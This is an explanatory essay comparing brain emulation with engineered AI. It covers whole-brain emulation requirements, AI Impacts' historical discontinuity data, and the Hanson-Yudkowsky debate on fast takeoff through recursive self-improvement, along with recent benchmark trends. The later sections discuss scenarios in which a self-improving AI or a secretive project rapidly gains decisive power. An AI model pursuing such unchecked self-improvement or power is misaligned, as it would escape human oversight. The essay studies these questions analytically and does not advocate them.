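# Steps or leaps toward human-level machine intelligence, and whether brain emulation could come first

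## Two routes to human-level machine intelligence

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine that can do essentially all the cognitive work a human can. That includes narrow skills such as chess, but also learning an unfamiliar trade, planning a project over several months and dealing with other people. There are two broad ways to build such a machine. Engineers can design and train it, as the AI industry does today, or they can scan a human brain in great detail and run the result as software. Engineered systems already do a good deal of skilled professional work, but nobody has yet copied a human brain.

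Progress on the two routes may differ in pattern as well as speed. A technology can advance through many small, useful improvements, or it can yield little for decades and then arrive nearly complete. The pattern on each route affects which one reaches human level first and how much warning people get.

### From copying to designing

Engineered AI (older writings call it "de novo AI") is AI that people design and train without copying a particular brain. Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is software that reproduces the function of a particular brain by simulating its scanned structure. Brain-inspired or "neuromorphic" AI falls between the two, borrowing principles or algorithms from the brain without copying a particular one. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treated these as three separate pathways. Strictly speaking, brain-inspired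 AI is a kind of engineered AI, but it needs its own name because it draws on the same neuroscience that emulation needs, and a finding from an emulation laboratory could end up in it.

The two routes have no sharp boundary between them, because the brain could be copied to various degrees. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains the range. A very close copy would have much the same mind as the person scanned. A looser one might be humanlike without being any particular person, and a still looser one might do some human tasks but be alien in other respects. An AI that used only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human. The artificial neural networks behind today's leading AI systems are closer to design than to copying, because their units are drastically simplified neurons and their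 abilities come from training.

Most of the vocabulary for copying the brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that followed a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computing experts in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics the internal causes that produce them. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might simulate that person's answers, but nothing inside it would correspond to the person's neurons.

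They also define the distinction formally. A system in state x(t) at time t receives an input I and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

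Taken literally, that standard is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own background noise. Under this test, the copy only has to do something the original might have done.

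On this definition, copying a brain requires much less understanding than designing a mind. An emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Its programmers don't need to know why a given patch of cortex is laid out as it is. If the brain uses synchronised rhythms to tie a perception together, for instance, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if the programmers don't know about them.

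A 2011 workshop report argued that brain-inspired AI should be easier than brain emulation, because reverse-engineering Microsoft Windows is hard and reverse-engineering a brain must be harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) replied, following the economist Robin Hanson, that emulation is closer to porting a program to a new machine. People can run Windows inside VirtualBox, a program that imitates computer hardware, without understanding how Windows works.

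The comparison makes emulation look somewhat easier than it is, because there is documentation for computer hardware but not for neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation requires some functional understanding. Researchers need theories to determine which data matter, and they need to know enough about what the brain does to check whether the copy does it too. The later argument depends partly on how much understanding is needed.

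### The three technologies an emulation needs

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece while keeping track of which severed fibres belong together. The finest structures, such as the thinnest nerve fibres and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit, measure about 50 nanometres or less. The workshop participants settled on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of about 1.2 litres contains roughly 10²¹ blocks of that size, so storing even one byte per block would fill a billion one-terabyte disks. In 2008 electron microscopy was the only method that seemed able to resolve synaptic connections, but it shows little of a cell's chemical state.

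Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in lost data and trace each fibre through thousands of slices. It then has to find the synapses, identify each cell's type, and estimate how strongly and quickly each part responds. The response estimates are uncertain because a picture of a synapse does not measure its behaviour. Tracing can cost far more than imaging. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping a mouse's connectome, which consists of its 70 million neurons and the connections between them. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that human checking of the automated traces would add $7–21 billion.

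Simulation, or running the model, requires memory to hold the brain's state, processors to update it, and fast links between processors, because neurons in distant regions influence one another. The emulation also needs a simulated or robotic body and surroundings for that body to act in. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days, and a faithful copy of a brain would presumably develop them too.

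These technologies have different sources of funding. Demand from games, business and science funds faster computers regardless of any interest in brain emulation. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on smaller research budgets. There is hardly any demand outside emulation for a few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and inferring a neuron's function from its image, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged progress on these the hardest to forecast.

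### How much detail the copy must keep

The demands on all three technologies depend on how finely the model has to represent the brain. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it and adds something.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
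| 2. Brain regions | Each region as a functional unit, with its links to other regions |
| 3. Neuron populations | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
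| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table require less understanding of thought but more computing power. A level 1 model would be small, but its makers would have to know how thought works. At level 10 they would need to know little beyond mechanics, but they would also need a computer and a scanner that may never exist. The computing demands grow because there are more objects to track, each object has more properties, and faster processes have to be simulated in shorter time steps. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses. Even a modest refinement,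 such as including short-term changes in synaptic strength, adds one to three variables per synapse, so the program has to store and update hundreds of trillions of additional numbers.

An informal poll at the workshop pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others suspected that the first emulations might need the finer detail of level 8 or 9, even if later ones needed only level 4 or 5. The poll was a show of hands among interested experts, so it is limited evidence. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or finer is probably necessary to capture everything neurons compute. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports Bostrom's estimate that running one emulation would take at least one of the fastest supercomputers of 2014.

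The poll relied on an untested assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. It holds that, at some level, the larger and slower processes no longer depend on the details of the smaller and faster ones. Computers have this property, since a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons do, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains also lack it, emulation at any practical level of detail will fail. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that a working model would have to simulate the brain down to its molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

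The standard of success also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria begin with a parts list and a complete scan, neither of which is yet an emulation. Next comes a model that shows basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an individual emulation, the next level, also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Human-level machine intelligence requires only the species-generic standard, because a copy without its donor's childhood memories could still do the donor's job if it could learn.

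### Steps, leaps and the order of arrival

Either route might advance step by step or by back-filling. On a step-by-step path, each system improves modestly on an earlier working system that people at least partly understand. A home baker works this way by changing the flour one week and the oven temperature the next, with a fair idea of what each change did to the loaf. Back-filling means obtaining a complete working system first, then supplying the understanding and intermediate capabilities that were skipped. A gardener who roots a cutting from a neighbour's rose gets a complete rose without breeding simpler ones or knowing botany, and can learn the botany later by pruning and experimenting.

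Engineered AI seems likely to advance in steps and emulation to arrive in a leap, but neither is certain. A single new idea could advance AI design a long way at once. The roadmap for emulation has intermediate milestones, from a worm through insects, mice and larger mammals to a human. If researchers learn enough about brains along the way to build brain-inspired AI, that AI may arrive before a human emulation does. The opposing view is that researchers can copy a brain without understanding most of how it works, so there would be little partial knowledge to exploit before then.

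Between 2008 and 2014, when this debate took shape, human-level AI and brain emulation both seemed far enough off that people might still influence which came first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay put the probability of human-level AI within 300 years at about 75%, barring major disasters. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues devoted several chapters of their exchange on sudden AI progress to emulations. Experts disagreed about whether emulation was a contender. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence included emulation among their choices, but none of the hundred most-cited AI researchers who replied did.

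Some people hoped emulation would come first because they thought it would be safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists the supposed advantages: people know roughly how human minds perform, an emulation would inherit human values, and the transition might go more slowly. Bostrom doubted each of them. Humans often treat others badly, and an emulation accurate enough to be economically useful might still not preserve its donor's values. Work on emulation might also yield brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom considered the more dangerous kind. Even successful emulation might only postpone the problem, since a second transition, from emulations to engineered AI, could follow.

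The Center on Long-Term Risk was more hopeful about that second transition. Emulations would run on the same kind of hardware as the AI they built, so the AI would not outpace them merely by being digital. Participants in the 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at 14% whether emulation or brain-inspired AI came first or AI built on mathematical principles did.

Another point in emulation's favour was its predictability. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as roundworms before humans, which would give society time to prepare. How much time depends on the size of the steps between a worm and a person. Sandberg and Bostrom thought those steps could be gradual if computing power was the last of the three technologies to mature, and rapid if the last was scanning resolution or the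 interpretation of scans.

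## What makes an advance a leap and not a step

Whether an improvement is a leap depends on the trend before it as well as on its size. If a technology doubles in performance every year, one more doubling is an ordinary step, but the same doubling after a century of near-stagnation would be a leap.

### Counting the years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study by a group that researches the future of AI, makes this comparison in years. A discontinuity is progress that arrives well before the date the earlier trend implied, and its size is the number of years by which it came early:

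size = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last level

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. On that trend it would be 610 today, but a new machine reaches 800. The extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

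The formula subtracts the time that passed, so progress that only catches up with the past trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once, the discontinuity is zero (AI Impacts, 2019).

Whether an advance counts as a leap also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so it makes sense to measure their progress in doublings. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, fits the warship data better, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Because the choice of curve can matter this much, the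 researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This is a subjective judgment, so another team might disagree.

### Ten large leaps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of graphs with sudden bends. By 2020 its researchers had examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends contained a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress, and fifteen of those contained a jump of at least a hundred years' worth. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, these proportions are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

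They counted 88 substantial jumps, which came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
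| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| 1987 | Yttrium-based superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

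Large leaps are rare, but they account for a fair amount of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that the chance of a large, robust jump in a given trend was about 0.1% a year, yet such jumps supplied about 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The data are patchy, and Grace expected corrections to change no more than three entries in the list of ten such jumps.

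Several of the ten were leaps in one feature of a product that was otherwise unimpressive. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small payload and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Across the study, trends in product features such as size or height averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

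Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggested two possible reasons to expect value for money to rise more smoothly than any single feature. First, people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Second, people tend to take up a project as soon as it is worth the money. A project that would be a great bargain this year was probably a decent deal last year, so someone would already have done it.

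An advance's fame turned out to be a poor guide to whether it was a leap. Penicillin produced no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the records are too unreliable for the jump to count as robust.

Leaps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a leap. Grace described this as a quick observation that still needed checking. If it holds, a leap is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

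### A tower, a bomb and a cipher

A few months before AI Impacts published its first results, Grace argued in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that technology almost always advances fairly smoothly. Other participants replied with possible exceptions. Three of these exceptions are useful tests of the definition, because a leap in what people know, a leap in what a device can do and a leap in its practical effect don't always happen together.

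A participant called SilentCal suggested the world's tallest structure as a possible example of a leap. Grace replied that new record-holders were usually about 10% taller than the last, that the latest was about 60% taller, and that both increases were more or less incremental. Grace thought that people who predict discontinuous progress in AI have in mind something more than 100 times better within a short period.

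A 60% improvement can still be a considerable leap when measured in years of earlier progress, if that progress was slow. The record for buildings rose from 187 metres in 1908 to 509 metres in 2004, or about 3.4 metres a year. Dubai's Burj Khalifa then added 319 metres, or about 60%, in six years. At the old rate that would have taken about 95 years, so the building came roughly 90 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives the same figure.

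Whether the Burj Khalifa counts as a leap also depends on which structures it is compared with. Among all freestanding structures, including towers that nobody lives or works in, it was only 32 to 35 years early. Among structures of every kind, it isn't on the list of substantial jumps, because television masts held up by cables had passed 600 metres by 1963. The leap was in performance on one measure, height, and had little practical effect. Beyond a certain height, towers no longer serve a practical purpose, according to *Will there ever be another world's tallest building?*, an article from the construction media channel The B1M.

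Paul Crowley, another participant, suggested nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another eleven doublings, or more than 5,000 years of progress at that rate. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years. There was a leap in knowledge too, because physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938.

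The practical effect is harder to judge. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Including their share of development costs, the bombs cost $111,000 per ton. So explosive power per dollar did not clearly improve. But one aircraft could now do the work of a large fleet, and Grace noted that aircraft and crews cost far more than the bombs they carried. The cost of destroying a target may therefore have fallen abruptly, though Grace did not try to calculate it.

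Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offered a physical explanation for why there was no gradual transition from TNT to the atomic bomb. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. Engineers also could not start with a weak version, because a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material, the critical mass. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which yielded only 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that even the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons in energy per weight, which is the measure in question.

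Physics may not be the whole explanation. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one contributor argued that the suddenness was also partly due to the rapid expansion of uranium and plutonium production. About 90% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, went on factories and nuclear material, which supports this point. Another contributor complained that people can make any historical leap disappear by choosing the measure and time window to suit their story. That is a fair warning, but people who want to find leaps can choose measures and time windows to suit their story too.

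The bomb is also a popular analogy for AI. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) warned that this analogy confuses two events. One is when a pile of uranium reaches critical mass and its reaction accelerates, which some writers compare to an AI improving itself faster and faster. The other is the historical jump from chemical to nuclear explosives. That jump came from a gap between two natural sources of energy, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart to it in AI.

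Crowley's other example was Nimbus, a cipher with a 128-bit secret key that Alexis Machado submitted to a European competition in September 2000. According to Crowley, the designer believed that nobody could break it with less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Furman (2002), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of Nimbus*, broke it with the work of about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, encryptions, which is less by a factor of 2¹¹⁸, or roughly 3 × 10³⁵.

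Furman encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a chosen pattern of bits, then compared the results. Nimbus encrypts a message in five rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key, reverses the order of the bits, and multiplies the result by an odd number derived from the key. Cryptographers had thought that multiplication would destroy any useful pattern. Furman found that one pattern, a zero followed by 62 ones and another zero, survives the multiplication about half the time. Reversing the bits doesn't change it because it reads the same in both directions, so it survives all five rounds about once in 32 attempts. Furman could recover the whole key with 256 chosen messages.

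This was a leap in insight. It was also a leap in performance, because reading Nimbus messages without the key went from hopeless to trivial. But AI Impacts' formula can't measure the leap in years, because Nimbus was less than a year old, so there was no trend of steadily improving attacks to extend, and 2¹²⁸ was an untested estimate of difficulty. The practical effect was probably small, since Nimbus was still only a candidate. Crowley added that such collapses are rare among older ciphers, presumably because analysts have had years to find the weaknesses.

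### Speed, surprise and uncertain dates

Fast progress can be smooth. One participant in the 2014 discussion said that genome sequencing improved faster than exponentially while investment was at its highest, so the human genome project did the largest part of its sequencing in its final year. The participant didn't call this a jump, reserving that word for changes that take weeks. Land speed records also began rising much faster around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, going from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no record was as much as ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones.

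Whether an advance looks like a leap or a step depends partly on how often people measure progress. Less than seven years separated the discovery of fission from the first nuclear explosion. Grace calculated that if explosives had improved evenly over that period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Monthly figures would then have shown a very steep slope, while one figure from before the war and one from after it would have shown a jump.

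How much an advance surprises people depends on what they expected, so it may not match the size of the advance. Physicists had taken the standard theory of superconductivity to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The larger jump, of 140 years, came in 1987, after the theoretical shock, from a related ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2014 discussion, thought AI might surprise people even without a burst of technical progress, because they could fail to understand how close to human level their systems already were.

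Disagreement about when emulation and engineered AI might arrive also leaves open how large a jump either would make. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several technologies it required did not yet exist. He thought engineered AI was harder to rule out, since someone might conceivably have the right idea and write the program on an ordinary computer. One participant doubted this contrast, asking why AI should need only a clever idea when it might need an equally long engineering effort.

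### Steady inputs and sudden outputs

Steady progress in an input, such as skill, sometimes produces a leap in output. Grace illustrated this with a civilisation that keeps advanced nanotechnology locked up nearby. People outside get a little better at picking locks each year, but for a long time they have no nanotechnology. Then they open the lock and get all of it at once.

Transatlantic flight followed this pattern. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, aircraft gained speed and range without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When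 Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it has to reach about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. The first missile able to make the crossing was bound to break the record by a huge margin, unless aircraft came close to that speed first. Grace pointed out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump and its approximate date.

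Such a forecast requires knowing where the threshold is. Engineers knew the width of the Atlantic, but nobody could have predicted when Furman's attack would come, because nobody knew that Nimbus had a flaw. Brain emulation falls between these cases because researchers can track the speed of scanners and computers but disagree about how much detail a working copy needs.

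## Whether AI advances by many small improvements or a few large ones

Steady work on engineered AI could end in a jump if there is a threshold ahead, as there was for aircraft crossing the Atlantic. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Most of the arguments on both sides predate today's AI systems, so they can now be tested against how AI has developed since.

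### How a leap could happen

The simplest argument for a leap is that researchers are missing an idea. It needs three premises: general intelligence rests on a few deep principles, a machine that lacks one of them performs poorly however good the rest of it is, and little work remains once somebody finds the last one. Decades of modest results could then end in sudden success. Yudkowsky found it very odd to suppose that researchers already had all the major insights, since nobody seemed to understand, for example, how a mind can reason about itself.

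Brian Tomasik replied to this argument from Bostrom's book in a 2014 Center on Long-Term Risk essay. Neural networks, which look like a breakthrough in hindsight, came in stages. Researchers began with a single layer of artificial neurons, then learned to stack layers, train the stack by passing errors backwards through it, and make it very deep. Tomasik guessed that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning cut error rates by perhaps half. That can be worth a lot of money, but it is far short of the many orders of magnitude a sudden takeoff would need. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, had never seen one reasonable design hugely outperform another. This evidence doesn't rule out a missing insight, since the years before its discovery would look much the same.

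Bostrom also suggested that an AI might improve suddenly once it could read, because it could then absorb the whole internet. Tomasik doubted that the ability to read would arrive all at once. He argued that an AI with a six-year-old's comprehension would come before one with a ten-year-old's, and that the makers of the earlier AI would already have fed it everything they could find. Roughly this happened with OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on millions of web pages in 2019 although it could barely write a coherent paragraph, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Later models were trained on more text and had better comprehension.

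The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is harder to dismiss because it is a real case. The two species have brains of the same general plan and diverged only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet humans have been to the moon. A small change in design can therefore make an enormous difference to what a mind achieves, and AI developers might stumble on such a change. Yudkowsky added that human ancestors were never selected for their ability to invent guns or space shuttles. If each of those inventions had required its own adaptation, humans could not have made them, so the human brain must have acquired something very general.

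Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their failure to develop it is weak evidence of what a serious attempt would produce at that stage. AI companies do try to make every system useful, so usefulness should grow gradually. How well his argument applies depends on how developers train AI. Language models pick up many skills as a by-product of learning to predict text, much as humans gained technological ability as a by-product of selection for other things. But laboratories also train the models directly on programming and mathematics, which fits Christiano's account better.

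Another reply is that culture explains why humans pulled so far ahead of other apes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that people without inherited knowledge are not much more intelligent than other apes. On this account, the great change came when one species began to accumulate knowledge across generations. A machine slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would not repeat that leap, because it would join a civilisation that already does so. Those who expect a leap answer that AI systems might build on what they know much faster than people, who sleep, age, die and cannot copy themselves.

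AI could also leap by improving itself. Tomasik put this argument into two equations, in which I is the intelligence of AI systems at time t. While people do all the work, intelligence rises at a constant rate c that depends on human engineering ability:

dI/dt = c, so I = ct + constant

Once AI systems do the work, more intelligent systems make faster progress:

dI/dt = kI, so I = Ae^(kt)

The first equation gives a straight line and the second an exponential curve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also consider hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. If dI/dt = kI², for instance, intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. They add that real systems meet obstacles long before then, so the curve usually flattens into an S-shape.

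Exponential growth can be slow. Suppose human engineers add 10 units of ability a year to a system that starts at 100. Self-improvement at 5% a year would add only 5 units in the first year and take about 25 years to overtake the engineers' steady progress. Tomasik made the general point that the constants matter, and raised several other doubts. Engineers today are improving systems less intelligent than themselves, which should be easier than improving an equal. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Computers made chip designers far more productive for decades, but chips did not improve any faster, because the design problems grew too. And if AI speeds up one part of research, the slower parts still limit overall progress.

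Tomasik conceded that speed is a strong argument for a leap. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would be worth about 10,000 engineers, and its owners could copy it. Hanson thought this would give a one-time boost rather than a permanently higher growth rate, but that boost could still transform the balance of power between people and machines.

### Why progress might come in steps

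Hanson argues that to be much better at learning in general, an AI project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Each kind needs its own small innovations, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He concludes that no single team or idea is likely to get far ahead.

To test this, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that the company plans to work in private until it can take over most industries. Douglas Engelbart came closest to building one. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because good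 tools take "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools helped the team write and share documents but did not make its members more intelligent. An AI that designed a better AI designer would feed its gains straight back into the design process. Hanson allowed that human intelligence might have needed a few big innovations too, at least one of which other primates lacked. But he said AI researchers might already have all the big ones and still need more small ones, so progress would still be gradual.

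Christiano argues that before anyone can train a very powerful AI, someone can train a slightly worse one. If the slightly worse one is valuable, somebody will sell it, and the world will begin to change before the powerful one arrives. Grace gave much the same reason for expecting value for money to rise smoothly in most technologies.

The standard reply is that before evolution produced humans it produced *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, and *Homo erectus* did not transform the world. One participant in a 2021 discussion, imitating Yudkowsky, calculated what a similar gap might be for AI. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago and life began about 3.8 billion years ago, so the same fraction of AI's 65-year history is less than two weeks. Yudkowsky called it a good imitation. By this calculation, having a precursor might offer little reassurance, but the calculation assumes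 that AI development follows the same proportional timing as evolution, and there is no particular reason why it should.

Bostrom expected money and talent to pour in once an AI reached human level, which would speed up the last stretch. Tomasik replied that companies and armies would invest heavily before then. Tomasik was right about this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware for AI grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over the past decade, which compounds to nearly ten-thousandfold. Tomasik had imagined a factor of 10, or perhaps 50, in an all-out arms race.

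### The case for a leap from a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a leap could still come from outside the current approach. Today's language models learn largely by imitating what people have written. Byrnes expects a later kind of AI to work things out for itself, using a fairly simple learning method like the one in the brain's cortex. Early versions would be worse than language models at anything people care about, so hardly anyone would notice them. Byrnes estimated that once one did something impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of work would remain before superintelligence. In this scenario, Christiano's slightly worse version would exist but have no effect on the world.

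Critics objected that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. The brain's method might therefore consist of twenty separate innovations, and a team that had found five of them would have a somewhat useful AI and years of work ahead. However, people need not rediscover these innovations in evolution's order. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. A rat's brain may also already contain every important innovation, with the human brain differing mostly in size.

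Nobody has built the kind of AI that Byrnes describes, so the steady progress of language models cannot refute Byrnes's argument. As language models improve, a new kind of AI has to do more before it impresses anyone, which makes it more likely to appear suddenly. But if language models reach human level first, the leap will come too late to affect when human-level AI arrives.

### Sudden scores and smoother trends

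Scores on individual tests seem to support the idea of leaps. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, the ARC Prize organisation reported a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%.

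Some of that suddenness comes from the way tests work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard model in which a system's chance of answering a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose every question on a test were equally hard and ability rose at a constant rate. A score that went from 3% to 96% in eighteen months would be about 22% after six months and 72% after twelve. The score would rise by about 50 percentage points in the middle six months without any leap in ability.

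Two other things exaggerate the jumps. Researchers tend to write a new test when models have mastered the old one, so scores on the new one start near zero. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard setup.

Researchers combine tests to track progress over longer periods. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index merges 37 of them into one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers timed human experts on tasks ranging from software chores of a few seconds to research problems of about eight hours.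 This range let them place GPT-2 and the models of 2025 on one graph.

At first they found that the horizon doubled fairly steadily every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR added more tasks and revised its figures, mostly within the earlier margins of error (METR 2026). The recent trend now looked much steeper, and *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the revision, put it at about tenfold a year. The trend may be less steep than it looks. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not measure its horizon very precisely.

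Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, then checking how well each curve predicted later results it had held back. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models had.

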